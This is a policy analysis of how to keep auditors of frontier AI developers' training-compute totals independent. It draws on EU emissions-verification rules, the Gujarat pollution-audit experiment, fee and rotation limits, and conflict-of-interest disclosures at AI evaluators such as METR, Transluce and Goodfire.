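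### How many people rotation needs

A verifier that lets its lead auditors serve for the full five years needs three people qualified to lead, even if it has only one client. One leads the audit. Another acts as the independent reviewer, who must meet the same competence requirements. The third takes over when the first goes on a break.

A lead auditor on a break from a client probably can't review that client's file. The regulation defines verification as the activities a verifier carries out to issue its report, which include the review. CEAOB recommends the same restriction for company audits, because a former lead partner would be too familiar with the client to review the work objectively.

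EA's answer allows a firm to manage with two people if they swap roles before either has led for five consecutive years. The two would then take turns reviewing each other's work. An auditor might hesitate to criticise a colleague's file this year if they expect that colleague to review theirs next year.

The three-person arrangement also has a weakness, because the same reviewer could stay for decades. CEAOB recommends that reviewers of company audits rotate on the same terms as lead partners. If the EU's rule of five years on and three off applied to both roles, each person could work on a client for 62.5% of the time. Filling both roles would take 2 ÷ 0.625 = 3.2 people, so the verifier would need four.

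The number of auditors that five AI developers need depends mainly on whether they would share them. If each developer insists on auditors who never work for a rival, the five need 15 people qualified to lead. At any time, five of those people would be on a break or waiting for their turn, with no frontier developer to audit. If all five developers share the same auditors, three people would satisfy the rotation rule, because an auditor on a break from one developer can still work for another. In general, each group of developers that shares auditors needs at least three.

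If one person can lead two audits a year, auditing five developers takes three lead auditors at any time. With reviewers and some spare capacity, the total would more realistically be five or six people, which is still far below 15.

Qualified people would be hard to find at first, since few have both the auditing experience and the technical knowledge that the EU requires of a lead auditor. The EU's rules help a little by letting reviewers consult a technical expert on questions they can't assess themselves. A verifier can't outsource the review to another firm, but it can hire an individual on contract if it takes full responsibility for the work. Under a similar rule, small compute auditors could share some freelance reviewers.

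The main obstacle to sharing auditors between developers is that, after a few years, five or six auditors could know the trade secrets of every leading developer. Rotation would spread this knowledge, since an auditor on a break from one developer would naturally move to another. The EU's rules require verifiers to keep clients' information confidential, but an engineer who has seen how one developer solved a problem will still know the solution when a rival asks why its own cluster is slow.

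Developers would have good reason to object to sharing auditors with rivals, but sharing could be partial. Auditors could spend part of their break on smaller companies that exceed the EU's compute threshold but not the higher American one. By the time they moved to a direct rival, some of what they knew would be out of date. Dividing developers into two groups, each with its own auditors, would require at least six people. Keeping auditors with one developer would also create a risk, because an auditor with no other frontier client during a three-year break might take a job at that developer.

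### Exemptions for small firms

Accountancy rules make allowances for firms with too few people to rotate. Under South Africa's code, in acts.co.za's *Auditing Profession Act, 2005* (2005), rotation "may not be an available safeguard" in a firm with only a few auditors who have the necessary knowledge and experience. Trinidad and Tobago's accountancy institute approved an exemption for such firms in July 2017, provided other safeguards are in place, according to ICATT's *Long Association of Senior Personnel Including Partner Rotation with an Audit Client* (2025).

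Under the international code, only the relevant regulator can grant this exemption, and it can attach conditions (IESBA, 2019). The partner may stay on the audit as long as those conditions are met. The code's safeguards against familiarity include regular quality reviews by people inside or outside the firm, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *1071 Job Rotation*.

The United States has an exemption for small firms too. Lead partners who audit listed companies normally have to leave after five years and stay away for five. Under staff guidance from the Securities and Exchange Commission, reproduced in PwC (2003), a firm should check at the end of each calendar year whether it still qualifies. If it has grown too large, its lead partner may finish the client's next annual audit and must then follow the normal rule.

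Article 43 has no exemption for small verifiers, but the one-year gap has much the same effect because two people can cover a client by swapping roles. An explicit exemption with conditions would be better, because a verifier that uses the gap doesn't have to ask permission or accept an outside review in return.

In a new market for compute audits, almost every firm would qualify for an exemption for firms with few experts. If the regulator granted it automatically, the rotation rule would have little effect. The regulator could instead exempt one named lead auditor at one developer for a year or two, and require an outside reviewer to examine the most important judgements, such as which runs the auditor allowed the developer to leave out. The American annual check would be useful because a firm with three qualified people this year might have six next year.

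A permanent exemption would give firms less reason to train anyone else. A small firm earns more by using its one expert on every audit than by paying a second person to learn. The regulator could require an exempted firm to train a successor, who would lead part of the audit before the exemption ends.

### Counting years or training runs

Limiting a lead auditor's term in calendar years suits emissions verification because every plant reports once a year and changes slowly. A lead auditor might spend five days a year at a refinery, or 25 days in total before having to leave after five years. An auditor who sat with an AI developer's engineers throughout a 90-day training run would reach 25 working days in five weeks. Five years of such work would give the auditor far more contact with the developer than an emissions auditor has with a plant.

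If a developer trained three large models a year, the same lead auditor could make the decisions about discarded runs for 15 models in five years. The Responsible Minerals Initiative, which organises audits of companies that process minerals, bases rotation on the number of audits instead of years. A firm may audit the same facility three times in a row before another firm takes over, according to the initiative's *How does auditor rotation process work*.

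A similar rule for compute might require a new lead auditor after three large training runs, but the break would also have to be shorter. If one person leads for *a* years and then takes a break of *b* years, the number of lead auditors a client needs is at least (*a* + *b*) ÷ *a*, rounded up. The last column of the table adds a permanent reviewer.

| Time as lead | Break | Lead auditors | Total with a reviewer |
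|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 3 years | 2 | 3 |
| 2 years | 2 years | 2 | 3 |
| 1 year | 1 year | 2 | 3 |
| 1 year | 3 years | 4 | 5 |

Two people can alternate as lead auditor as long as the required break is no longer than the time as lead. A regulator could therefore replace five years as lead and a three-year break with two years of each, without needing more people. However, more knowledge would be lost, since someone in their first year back would lead every second audit.

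Counting runs also gives the developer some control over when its auditor leaves. A developer that disliked a strict auditor could split one project into three runs and reach the limit within months, or delay a run to keep a friendly auditor. Combining a time limit with a limit on runs would make this harder. The lead auditor could change after two years, or earlier if the regulator agreed that they had worked on an unusually large number of runs. The handover would happen between runs, because an auditor who arrives halfway through a run can't inspect what the developer has already discarded.

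## Whether an auditor can be impartial when the developer pays

Rotation changes who leads an audit, but the audited company still pays the firm. The EU's rules keep this arrangement, while researchers in India have tested what happens when a regulator replaces it.

### What the EU rules say about fees

An operator and its verifier agree on the price. The verifier estimates the hours from the complexity of the plant, its monitoring plan and its data systems. Article 9 of the European Commission's verification regulation requires the contract to allow for extra paid hours at least when the operator's systems prove more complex than expected, or when the verifier finds errors, missing data or departures from the plan. The verifier must also record the hours it allocated, which gives an accreditation body a way to spot a rushed job.

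Suppose a verifier quotes €7,200 to check a paper mill, for 60 hours at €120 an hour. Its auditors then find that two fuel meters have no calibration records, and they need another 25 hours. Under a fixed price, they would have to do the extra work unpaid or stop checking. Under Article 9, the verifier can bill another €3,000. The mill then pays 42% more than the quote because its verifier was thorough, and it might look for a less thorough one next year.

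Article 43 also requires a verifier to be independent of organisations that trade emission allowances, since they could profit from seeing a large emitter's figures early. Under the same article, common finances with an operator create a conflict of interest, and paying a consultancy for client referrals can create one too. An ordinary audit fee can hardly count as "common finances", because if it did, every verifier would have a conflict.

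The article sets no minimum or maximum fee and no limit on the share of income a verifier may earn from one client. It refers to a harmonised standard, a European technical standard that firms can follow to show they comply with the law, for further requirements on how verifiers organise themselves. ISO and IEC's general standard for verification firms recognises financial self-interest as a threat to impartiality, but the verifier still has to decide how much dependence is too much. The lack of an income limit probably matters little for a verifier with 93 clients, the EU average, but it would matter a great deal for a compute auditor with two.

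### Paying for a clean report in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on client-paid auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 its High Court ordered each plant with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

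The rules looked strict. Audit teams needed recertification every two years and could take on at most 15 plants a year. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, a limit that EU verifiers do not face. The regulator could also strike off auditors who filed false reports.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the regulator at 473 plants, most of them textile factories (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). To find out how honest ordinary audits were, they used "backchecks", in which engineers from independent colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit.

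The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, a type of air pollution, while the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors put 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the engineers found 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant meeting the standard.

Low prices were part of the problem. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. Some people in the industry told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the samples. They even gave some very clean plants readings just below the limit, probably because writing down a plausible number was cheaper than measuring.

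A compute auditor could make the same kind of error without wanting to please anyone. If the fee doesn't cover the work of recalculating a developer's total, the auditor might copy the utilisation figure from the developer's report. The EU's rule on extra hours does help with this.

A regulator could also look for reported compute totals that cluster just below the 10^26 FLOP threshold. But there may be only a dozen large models a year, so two or three totals in that range could be chance. Developers may also lawfully plan their training runs to stay below the threshold.

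### What happened when plants stopped choosing and paying

The researchers picked about half of the plants at random for a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit and a modest profit.
- Engineers backchecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning.
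- In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees for each audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. But they still made some false reports. They placed 39% of plants just below the limit for particulate matter, while the engineers found only 14% there.

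Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once. These firms reported 18 percentage points fewer compliant readings at plants under the new system than at plants that hired them directly, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad firms with good ones. The same firms in Gujarat became much more honest when their terms changed, although some psychologists have argued that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

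About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than plants under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The size of the difference depends on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

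Pollution seems to have fallen most at the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings that met the standard barely rose. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had most to fear from an honest report. It had cut off electricity or water to about one plant in ten at least once in the year before the experiment. Honest compute audits would likewise change developers' behaviour only if the authority acted on the findings.

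### Why the experiment can't show what payment does

The plants under the new system got all the changes at once, so the researchers can't tell how much of the improvement came from each one. Testing every combination of assignment, pooled payment and backchecks would have meant splitting the plants into eight groups of about 59, which they considered too small to give useful estimates.

They also expected the changes to work better together. A simple model shows why. An auditor who has found a violation gains by hiding it if

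q × V > r × L,

where q is how much an honest report raises the chance of losing the client, V is what the client's future business is worth, r is the chance that someone discovers a false report, and L is what the auditor loses if that happens.

Suppose an auditor expects $3 million in future profit from an AI developer, and reporting a problem would raise the chance of losing that developer as a client by 40 percentage points. An honest report then costs the auditor $1.2 million on average. If a false report would cost it $10 million when discovered, but has only a 5% chance of discovery, the average cost is $0.5 million, so the auditor is better off financially hiding the problem. Assigning auditors, instead of letting developers choose them, brings the added risk of losing the client close to zero. Backchecks with a 20% chance of catching a false report would raise its average cost to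 $2 million, more than the $1.2 million cost of an honest one.

A higher fee raises L, because an auditor that loses its licence gives up more income. But if clients still choose their auditors, it also raises V, so a well-paid auditor has more reason to please the client. Paying from a central pool without assigning auditors would leave q and V unchanged, because the developer's favourite would still get the work. Duflo and colleagues likewise say that plants would still shop for lenient auditors. This is a good reason to think that who chooses the auditor matters more than how it is paid, though the experiment did not measure this.

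The researchers have some separate evidence on accuracy pay. Under the new system, reported pollution fell during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began. It stayed flat at the other plants. The jump suggests that the pay made auditors more accurate, although the auditors had also just learned how accurate their first-year readings were, which might by itself have made some of them more careful.

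Higher pay probably wasn't enough by itself. Doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than skipping it, but the new fee was only 21,000 rupees higher than the old price. On average, auditors would have made more money by taking the new fee and continuing to invent readings, so the other changes must have given them a reason to stop.

Even under the old system, some auditors did good work. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *What Does Reputation Buy?*, suggest that these auditors stayed in business by using their reputations to shield certain clients from the regulator's attention. Plants with better auditors received fewer costly penalties, and the better auditors appeared to earn more from both auditing and consulting, though these estimates are imprecise. Brundage and colleagues expect reputation to keep AI auditors careful, but in Gujarat it didn't stop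 the rest of the auditors from inventing readings.

There are only five or six AI developers, too few for a similar test. One could be run in the EU ETS, whose 8,704 installations would make eight groups of 1,088. That is enough to study the effect of who pays the verifier separately from the effect of who chooses it, if countries paid engineers to repeat some of the checks. The results might differ from Gujarat's, since European verifiers face annual inspections and probably don't sell their reports for less than the cost of the work.

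### How much income may come from one client

Brundage and colleagues doubt that frontier AI auditors could keep each client below the usual limit of 10% or 15% of the auditor's income, and suggest that the limit may have to be higher.

An auditor that earns the same from each of its k clients gets 1/k of its income from each. It needs at least seven clients to keep each one's share within 15%, since 1/7 is 14.3% and 1/6 is 16.7%, and at least ten to keep it within 10%. If there are only five developers, an auditor that specializes in them can get the share down to 20% at best, and only by auditing all five.

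An auditor can also lower the share by earning money elsewhere. If each developer pays a fee F and the limit is s (written as a fraction, such as 0.15), an auditor with k developers as clients needs other income of at least

F × (1/s − k).

| Developers audited | 10% limit | 15% limit | 25% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9F | 5.7F | 3F |
| 2 | 8F | 4.7F | 2F |
| 5 | 5F | 1.7F | None |

A strict limit on the share of an auditor's income that can come from one developer therefore encourages the market to concentrate. If every developer paid $2 million and the limit were 15%, five auditors with one developer each would need about $57 million of other income between them, while one auditor with all five would need only $3.3 million. But if one firm did every audit, a developer that had to change auditors would have no other firm to hire.

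The limit also favours large firms with many other interests. Anthropic's fee would be a small part of Accenture's income, so Accenture could easily meet any of these limits, even though it also sells Anthropic's models to businesses. A specialist that only audited compute would fail them. A fee limit covers only one kind of dependence, and in this market it might exclude the firms with the fewest other ties to developers.

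A longer contract might work better. If a developer had to hire its auditor for five years and couldn't cancel without the regulator's consent, an unwelcome finding in the second year wouldn't cost the auditor its fee in the third. The auditor would again have a reason to please the developer as the contract neared its end, unless the developer couldn't renew it.

Even then, an auditor might go easy on one developer to attract the others. In Gujarat, a reputation for leniency could help an auditor win work from new plants as well as keep its existing clients. Five AI developers that regularly hire each other's staff would probably soon learn which auditor was the most lenient.

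### Who pays AI evaluators now

Organisations that assess AI models for safety get most of their funding from donations and from payments by developers. METR relies on donors and took no payment from OpenAI for its work on the Hugging Face break-in. Koivula and Tlaie think donations are too unpredictable to sustain the whole field.

Anthropic, by contrast, is paying Accenture directly for its work as an embedded evaluator. According to CNBC, Anthropic said it was doing so because the work was important and urgent, and that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation. It also said that long-term funding "should come from pooled or government sources".

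Andrew Freedman, the chief executive of Fathom, told CNBC that evaluators who depend on the large AI companies for revenue could have an incentive to "start rubber-stamping stuff". The government licensing that Fathom proposes would help mainly if the licensing body checked the evaluators' work. In the model above, licensing would raise r and L but not change q.

### Access as a form of payment

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer can still depend on it for access. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." She asks what they avoid saying as a result.

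Access to an unreleased model is valuable because it lets an evaluator publish research that others can't, which helps it attract staff and donors. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers take part voluntarily, so an assessor that wants to see the next model has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one. In the model above, refusing payment therefore makes V smaller but not zero.

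The table shows what a developer could take away after an unwelcome finding under four arrangements.

| Arrangement | The fee | Access | The next appointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer hires and pays the auditor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Donors pay, and the developer invites the evaluator | No | Yes | Yes |
| Compulsory fund pays and assigns, but access is voluntary | No | Yes | No |
| Compulsory fund pays and assigns, and the law requires access | No | Only by breaking the law | No |

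Most compute auditors would feel less pressure to please the developer than safety evaluators would. An accounting firm would gain little besides its fee from reading cluster logs. Epoch AI would have more reason to want an invitation back, because it publishes estimates of how much compute developers use. Confidential records would show it how accurate those estimates were, even if it could never publish what it had seen.

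An auditor's access also depends on the people who work at the company. OpenAI recently dismissed three employees, and two of them said they believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, CNBC reported. Whoever is right, employees who worry about their jobs will tell an auditor less. A compute auditor would rely heavily on what employees say, because the engineers who scheduled a developer's training runs know best why they abandoned some of them.

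Article 10 of the EU ETS verification regulation requires the operator to give its verifier the approved monitoring plan, a description of how data move through the company, its relevant correspondence with the authority and anything else needed for the audit. An operator that withholds evidence risks a negative opinion, and the authority may then make its own conservative estimate of emissions, which could leave the operator needing more allowances.

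A conservative estimate would work less well for compute. The developer in the earlier example used 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP at 35% utilisation. If the developer refused to show its logs, the authority could assume that the chips had run at full speed, which gives 7.8 × 10^26. But the developer was already above the 10^26 threshold, so the higher figure would not harm it. The estimate would put pressure only on developers that claimed to be below the threshold. For the others, the authority would need a fine or some other penalty for refusing access.

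Making access a legal duty has a drawback. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations assessed to satisfy a law tend to do only what it demands, and that assessors find it harder to win support for deeper changes. This is a serious concern for safety evaluations, which may depend on a developer volunteering problems that nobody thought to ask about. It matters less for a compute audit, because the regulator can list the records it wants in advance.

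### A fund with five contributors

A common fund would let developers pay for audits without paying their own auditors directly. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares the present system with bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could shop for the rating they wanted. She wants companies and governments to pool money for evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie's plan for such a fund, described earlier, relies mainly on developers' money.

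Gujarat's pool used money that the researchers had raised for the study, so the experiment can't show whether auditors stay honest when the companies they audit finance the pool. That depends on three decisions about how the fund works.

If five developers contribute equally to a fund that pays auditors, each provides 20% of the auditors' income, the same share as when one specialist audits all five and bills them directly. The fund helps only if a developer can't change its contribution after a bad report. If contributions are voluntary, a developer that leaves cuts the budget for every auditor by a fifth, including those that have never examined it, so an auditor might worry about offending any of the five.

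Contributions under Koivula and Tlaie's formula would also be unequal, because each company would pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. A company that spent $100 billion would pay $50 million, and one that spent $19 billion would pay $9.5 million. If the five companies paid $50 million, $40 million, $30 million, $20 million and $10 million, the largest contributor would provide a third of the money. A developer that rents its chips might pay very little, because buying the chips counts as capital spending by the company that owns them.

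Basing the payments on training compute would be fairer in one way, but developers would then save money on every FLOP they left out of their reports, however far above a threshold they were. Charging every developer above the threshold the same fee would avoid this, but it would make crossing the threshold more expensive.

A public authority could collect the contributions as a compulsory levy, one year in advance. If the fund also kept a full year's budget of $100 million in reserve, it could replace a missing annual contribution of $20 million for five years, long enough for the authority to take the company to court.

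In Gujarat, the researchers set the auditors' fee by taking the regulator's charges for collecting samples, applying them to an average plant and adding a small margin. A flat fee worked because most of the plants were textile factories of similar size. AI developers vary much more. One might train a single large model on its own cluster, while another rents chips from three companies and restarts its runs every few days. With a flat fee, an auditor would make the least profit on the most complicated audits, where cutting corners is also easiest.

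The fund could instead pay a fixed hourly rate and decide whether to approve extra hours. This would keep the EU's protection for thorough auditors without showing the developer a bill that rises when the auditor finds something. The fund would need someone who understood the work well enough to reject unnecessary hours. A fixed rate would also prevent a problem that Duflo and colleagues noticed. An auditor that set its own price could demand money in return for a good report if the plant couldn't switch to another auditor.

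Compute audits shouldn't cost the fund much. If each took four people for a year, at $400,000 a person, five audits would cost $8 million. That is 16% of the $50 million that five companies would contribute at the low end of Koivula and Tlaie's estimate.

The researchers in Gujarat had more willing auditors than they needed, so they could assign them at random, in proportion to the number of plants each could handle. A compute regulator might find that only one qualified auditor had no conflict of interest with a particular developer. It couldn't then choose at random, but this wouldn't weaken the auditor's independence much, because the developer still wouldn't choose the auditor. Random choice mainly stops the body that appoints auditors from favouring someone.

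If the fund chose the auditors, as Koivula and Tlaie propose, and the five developers had seats on its board, they could agree to keep out an auditor that all of them found too strict. It would be safer for the fund to hold the money and the regulator to appoint the auditors, so that no company has a vote on who examines it.

But neither a fund nor a government can protect an auditor from false evidence. An emissions verifier may rely on a laboratory's test of how much carbon a plant's coal contains, and a compute auditor would rely on a developer's logs. If the laboratory invents its results, or the developer deletes a training run from the logs before the auditor arrives, an impartial verifier or auditor may still approve the wrong total.

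## What conflict-of-interest declarations achieve

A regulator that appoints auditors needs to know which of them have ties to which developers. It can look up who owns an auditing firm, but perhaps only the auditors know that one of them holds shares in the developer, has a sister who works there or interviewed for a job there last week. A conflict-of-interest declaration requires them to put these ties in writing. Emissions verifiers must then take the person off the job, while AI evaluators mostly publish the tie and continue the evaluation.

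### What emissions verifiers must declare

Under Article 43(3) of the European Commission's verification regulation, a verifier may not assign employees or freelancers to a job in which they have an actual or potential conflict of interest. It must also have any freelancers it hires sign an agreement that they have no conflict and will follow its procedures.

Someone who has to sign that they have no conflict of interest can't honestly take a job where they have one, whereas someone who only has to list their ties can. If a freelance engineer's husband manages the fuel accounts at a cement works, she can't truthfully sign for that plant, so the verifier has to send someone else. She can still sign for a glassworks where she knows nobody.

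Employees don't have to sign this agreement. The regulation relies instead on the verifier's own systems to keep them impartial. Article 42 requires records on the impartiality of staff, and Article 43(6) requires a permanent process for keeping the verifier, its related organisations and everyone on the audit impartial. The process must include a mechanism to safeguard impartiality, but the regulation leaves the details to the European technical standard. One option would be a committee with outside members, who could check the client list for conflicts that managers might prefer to ignore.

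These records are mainly for the accreditation body. A verifier keeps them to show that it follows the rules, and neither article requires it to publish them, so people who live near the cement works would not know who had declared what. The accreditation body's inspectors can compare the records with employees' job histories, but they come once a year, perhaps long after the verifier has issued its report.

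A declaration can also go out of date. An auditor might sign in January and get a job offer from the plant in February. The verifier has to keep monitoring such risks, but it would probably learn of the offer only if the auditor mentioned it. A compute auditor embedded with a developer for months would have far more time to get an offer, so a compute rule should make auditors immediately report any approach about a job.

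The verifier also judges its own staff's conflicts, and it may lose money by finding one. If the only person qualified to lead an audit has a conflict, the verifier has to turn down the client. A large verifier can send another auditor, but a compute auditing firm with two or three qualified people often could not.

### What AI evaluators disclose

*Audit Cards* (2025) proposes standard information to accompany AI evaluations. It found that most reports at the time left out the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and the access they had.

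The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard tries to fix this. It has three main terms on independence:

- The developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator (section 2.2).
- The evaluator must publish a conflict-of-interest policy and follow it (section 2.3).
- The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation (section 2.4). A checklist with specific questions goes with this.

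Under the EU's rules, a potential conflict keeps a person off the job. Under section 2.4, it only has to appear in the report.

Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, which the evaluator wrote to meet section 2.3, shows how informative disclosure can be. In 2025, Transluce received 32% of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and another 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. Transluce took no money from the companies themselves and says it has never done a paid evaluation.

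If Anthropic had paid that 32% as fees, the share would have been more than twice the 15% limit common in other professions. Donations from many individuals are less of a threat to impartiality, because no single person can take all the money away. But the percentage alone doesn't show whether one donor gave all of it or 40 donors gave 0.8% each. If the donors hold much of their wealth in Anthropic shares, a damaging report about Anthropic could also leave them all with less to give at once.

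### Ties that the checklist misses

After Bak-Coleman criticised the Evaluator Forum's members in November 2026, people involved in the project pointed him to AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the standard has large gaps and that its writers ignored decades of experience with conflicts of interest in fields such as medicine.

His main example is the checklist's question about employment, which covers only evaluation staff who "simultaneously work" for the developer or its direct competitors. An evaluator who left the developer last month can answer no, and so can one who has just finished consulting for it or has a job offer from it. By contrast, the journal *PNAS* counts competing interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper.

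Bak-Coleman also objects that section 2.2 doesn't stop a competitor from controlling the evaluator, although the evaluator would have to disclose a competitor's shareholding. He thinks the standard is too lenient about family, friends and colleagues, and lets donors hold stakes in AI companies without disclosing them. In an invented example, a man gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, evaluates the company and then accepts a job there, and no specific question on the checklist would reveal any of this.

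The table compares AEF-1's specific questions, as Bak-Coleman describes them, with the EU's rules for emissions verifiers.

| Tie of a person on the team | AEF-1's specific questions | EU rules for verifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Works for the audited company now | Disclose | Barred |
| Left the company six months ago | Not covered | Barred, under the Commission's guidance |
| Is discussing a job there | Not covered | Barred, if this is a potential conflict |
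| Has a brother or sister there | Not covered | Barred, if this is a potential conflict |
| Works for an auditor partly owned by a competitor | Disclose | Not named, so the general rule decides |

Bak-Coleman also gives real cases. The researcher Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risk that AI could manipulate people's opinions, and contributed to OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated how GPT-4o behaves in conversations about mental health. This is a mild form of self-review, since the model was the same but the question was different. Another researcher, Tom Cunningham, left OpenAI for METR and worked on a METR report that evaluated OpenAI. Bak-Coleman says the AEF-1 checklist in that report doesn't show his previous job at OpenAI.

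Bak-Coleman does not show that the tie changed a finding in either case. He argues that readers should have been able to judge that for themselves, which seems fair, and the evaluators could have added "or in the past four years" to the question with almost no effort.

### The job talks during METR's assessment of Anthropic

According to Bak-Coleman, one of the evaluators on an assessment that METR published on 5 November 2026 was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but METR answered "No" to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment.

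The answer was correct, because the evaluator didn't work for Anthropic yet. METR did disclose the job talks in its own report, which is Bak-Coleman's source for them. The general duty to disclose therefore seems to have revealed a conflict that the specific question missed. METR could also have taken the evaluator off the assessment, as an emissions verifier would probably have had to do. California's law on AI auditors, AB 1405, would forbid such talks in the audits it covers.

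A reader who knows about the job talks still can't tell which way they might have biased the result. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and fast progress might appeal to investors but alarm regulators. The direction of bias is easier to predict in a compute audit, since a developer just above a threshold would nearly always prefer a lower figure.

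Readers also couldn't check METR's reasoning for signs of bias. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to state its conclusions about risk and to say whether its findings depended on the missing evidence.

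Other evaluators have similar terms. SecureBio follows AEF-1 and some extra rules of its own. It doesn't let developers redact results to hide poor performance, and it discloses when redactions affect its conclusions.

The public version of a compute audit would need similar redactions to protect trade secrets. A declared conflict is therefore more useful to a regulator that can read the whole file than to the public. Brundage and colleagues would give full reports to a company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public would get a summary or redacted version. A compute auditor's declaration should go to the regulator with the full report.

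Auditors might also be more honest in private declarations. An auditor who is looking for another job may not want their current employer to read about it in a published report.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and Goodfire

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the company's first embedded evaluators as METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which analyses what happens inside AI models. Bak-Coleman points out that Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar the assessment because of it. He acknowledges that the announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

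Anthropic probably owns very little of Goodfire. It invested $1 million, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese article that relays reporting by The Information. Goodfire was valued at $1.25 billion when it raised money in February 2026. Even if Anthropic's stake had grown tenfold in value by then, it would have been 0.8% of the company.

The same report describes a tie that looks more serious. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, about four times its February valuation. They didn't reach a deal, because Goodfire's managers thought the company might be worth more if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers. Goodfire's owners still know OpenAI might pay them billions, and a harsh assessment could make another offer less likely.

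The employment question on AEF-1's checklist would miss these takeover talks, and so would a question about who owns the evaluator now, but the general duty to disclose potential conflicts should cover them. METR's own policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, has a better test, in which staff write down the full details of a potential conflict, then consider whether a reasonable outsider who read them would trust the assessment materially less. Most reasonable people would probably want to know about a $5 billion offer. A compute auditor's declaration should include an open question like METR's alongside the specific ones, because nobody can list every kind of tie in advance.

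Goodfire's conflicts of interest may do limited damage because its findings will go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, from the newsletter thezvi, describes the arrangement as looking a lot like contract work. The conflicts would matter much more if a regulator relied on Goodfire's findings.

### What a regulator learns from a declared tie

Suppose 1,000 developers report compute totals below a threshold, and 100 of them should have reported totals above it. The real market is far smaller, but these numbers make the arithmetic easier. As in the earlier example about advice, an independent auditor finds 80% of the errors and an auditor with a conflict of interest finds 30%.

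| Auditor | Wrong totals approved | Correct totals approved | Share of approved totals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20 | 900 | 2.2% |
| Has a conflict | 70 | 900 | 7.2% |

In general, if a share p of the totals is wrong and the auditor misses a share m of the errors, the chance that an approved total is wrong is

pm ÷ (pm + 1 − p).

The regulator learns from the declaration that the second approval is about three times as likely to be wrong as the first, so it can look more closely or appoint another auditor instead of treating both approvals alike. But the declaration doesn't lower the 7.2% chance that the second approval is wrong, and if the regulator does nothing, 70 wrong totals still pass.

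In practice, the regulator wouldn't know m, because it would learn that the auditor owns shares in the developer but not how many errors this would cause the auditor to miss. It also can't adjust the total to account for the conflict. If an auditor with a conflict approves 0.95 × 10^26 FLOP, the regulator must still treat the law as either applying to the model or not, and knowing about the conflict doesn't settle which.

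Declaring a tie might also change how the auditor behaves. An auditor who expects closer scrutiny might take more care, but another might feel that admitting the tie was enough and worry less about being lenient. A regulator therefore shouldn't count on declarations to make auditors more careful.

### Shares and job offers

Brundage and colleagues' compromise on shares would ban lead auditors from holding them and require the rest to disclose theirs. Whether this is safe for compute audits depends on how much an auditor's shares would gain from a lenient finding.

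An auditor with $5 million of shares in a developer would lose $5,000 if a finding that brought one model under a state law lowered the developer's value by 0.1%. A safety auditor with the same holding whose findings delayed an important release might cause a 5% fall and lose $250,000.

An auditor with no shares might earn $200,000 a year and be discussing an $800,000-a-year job with the developer. If an unwelcome finding lowered the chance of getting the job by ten percentage points, it would cost the auditor $60,000 on average in the first year's pay alone. The developer's value would have to fall by 1.2% for the shareholder to lose as much.

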